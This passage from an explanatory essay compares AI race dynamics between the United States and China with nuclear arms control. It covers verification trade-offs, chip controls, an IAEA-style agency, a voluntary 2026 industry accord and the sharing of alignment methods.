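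Domestic interests also shape how each country describes its rival. OpenAI has argued that some American regulations, such as limits on training AI with copyrighted material, would hurt the country's chances against China. Rendall and colleagues say that much of the lobbying for a race comes from the technology industry, and they compare it with past groups that exaggerated foreign threats for their own benefit. Gavin's 151,000 army warheads and Makarov's surplus missiles are examples from the nuclear race. However, a threat may still be real even if some people profit from the fear of it.

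The last finding concerns agreements that leave the next technology unrestricted. SALT I froze the number of missile launchers, and both sides put more warheads on them. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on superintelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It sets no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because each company would gain as much as before from going faster, but that the audits could still make the work safer.

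### Proposals for agreements

Any limit on AI needs some way to check compliance. Katzke and Futerman describe a trade-off in such checks, identified by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Inspectors must see enough to detect cheating, but if they see too much, they learn things that could help their government win a war. A ban on the largest AI projects might avoid this problem for as long as those projects need huge buildings, because satellite photographs of data centres reveal little that is secret.

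A popular proposal is to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, because chips are physical objects and only a few companies can make the best ones. According to Hatz, its supporters admit that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it. Rendall and colleagues expect that better programs will eventually make superintelligence possible on ordinary hardware. Limits on chips could therefore gain time, but they would shift effort to software, much as SALT I shifted it to warheads.

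Other writers want an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants. Critics reply that the agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules, that software is much harder to monitor than uranium, and that no event has united governments about AI as Hiroshima did about the bomb. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. If they are right, the United States and China may not agree on much until both see the same danger.

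Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a bargain that could hold without an outside enforcer. The country that is behind gives up one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each keeps its side because it would lose what the other provides if it broke the bargain. When the rewards of leadership are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor too large.

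The least demanding proposal is to share safety methods, which a country can do without limiting its own work. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States too. Rendall and colleagues argue that the same logic applies to alignment, since no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Jeffrey Ding's research on nuclear safety cooperation, which Hatz summarises, suggests that sharing alignment methods would be harder than sharing information about locks. More complex technologies require the two sides to work together more closely and trust each other more, because explaining how to make a system safe can reveal how it works.
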